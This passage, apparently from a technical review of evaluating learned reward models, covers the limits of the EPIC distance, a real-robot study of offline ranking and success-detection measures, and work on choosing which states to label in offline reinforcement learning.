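where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of states and actions. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged, because the four terms change by $c$, $\gamma c$, $-c$ and $-\gamma c$, which cancel. This is a problem if a run can end early. In the earlier example of a running robot, subtracting 0.6 from the reward at every step made falling over the best choice, but the EPIC distance between the altered and original rewards would be 0. The random draws also combine states that could never follow one another, and a learned reward network may give arbitrary values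 for those transitions.

### Ranking and success detection on a real robot

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared offline measures of reward quality with the success of a real robot arm. Their reward model, Robometer, predicts task progress from a video as a number between 0 and 1. They tested the original model and four versions adapted with different kinds of recorded failure, such as videos of people failing at the task by hand.

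The researchers measured ranking and success detection on 250 recorded episodes that people had graded for partial success. The ranking score is Kendall's correlation, which compares how many pairs of episodes the model puts in the right order with how many it gets wrong. The success detection score (ROC-AUC) is the probability that a random success gets a higher average prediction than a random failure. They then used each of the five reward models to train the robot on three tasks, which gave 15 combinations of reward and task.

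Across those combinations, the correlation with the robot's success rate was 0.40 for ranking and 0.24 for success detection. Neither differs reliably from zero. If the 15 results are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for ranking runs from about −0.14 to 0.76, which is consistent with a strong correlation or none. Each success rate also comes from only 20 trials, so its standard error is up to 11 percentage points.

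The offline measures identified one broken reward. In a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer predicted about 50 per cent progress before any cup had moved, and training with it lowered the success rate from 45 to 5 per cent. The measures were less useful for choosing between working rewards. On a failed pouring attempt, the version adapted with simulated failures made similar predictions to the original, but it led to a success rate of 60 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the original.

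Thiruvenkadam and colleagues average the predictions over a whole episode, so their measures cannot detect a reward that rises at the wrong moment. Their robot also kept practising during training, and a person marked each attempt as a success or failure. Every reward included that mark, and none of the six conditions used the mark alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the person's marks, so these results are only indirect evidence about offline preference learning.

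### Which labels matter

A theorem in Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, helps explain why average accuracy can mislead. In their setting, a label is the true reward of a recorded step instead of a comparison. For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that with high probability

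$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Gamma(D)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]} .$$

The term $\Gamma(D)$ depends on the recordings $D$, and no choice of labels can reduce it. In the other term, $\sigma(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about a step and $\alpha$ sets the width of its confidence interval. This term is averaged over the steps that the best policy $\pi^*$ would take, whereas held-out accuracy is averaged over the recorded steps. Suppose the best policy spends 90 per cent of its time in states that make up 1 per cent of the data. A reward model that is wrong in those states and right everywhere else is right on 99 per cent of the recorded steps but wrong on 90 per cent of the steps the best policy takes.

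Nobody knows the best policy's steps in advance, so Zhang and colleagues choose to label steps that are uncertain and likely to lead to states with high estimated value. The table gives the percentage of states that needed labels for IQL to reach a given fraction of the return it gets when every step is labelled.

| Dataset | Target | Their method | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
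| maze2d-medium | 95% | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| maze2d-large | 95% | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| halfcheetah | 95% | 0.71 | 2.49 | 7.06 |
| halfcheetah | 80% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In the mazes, a set of well-chosen labels is more useful than a random set ten times its size, so the number of labels alone is a poor measure of how much they contribute. On halfcheetah, the choice of labels hardly matters for reaching the target of 80 per cent of the full return. Such targets make no allowance for the return a policy gets without labels, which can be large. In Li and colleagues' experiments on halfcheetah-medium-replay, behaviour cloning scored about three-quarters of what ATAC reached with the true reward, so much of the 80 per cent may require no labels.

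In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) looked for the most useful states to label in small grid worlds and simplified Atari games, treating every unlabelled reward as zero. The best sets contained states along the best routes, nearby states from which an agent could recover after a slip, and states with penalties.

The best way to find such states depends on the task. In a world with a cliff, labelling 30 per cent of the states at random led to an average return of −1,275, while choosing states that the current policy visits led to −93. In a world of two rooms with half the states labelled, random choice earned 0.7 out of 1, while choosing states in proportion to how often they occur in the recordings earned 0.2. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks between regions, which the recordings rarely visit but every successful route has to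 cross. Accuracy on randomly drawn clips gives these states very little weight.
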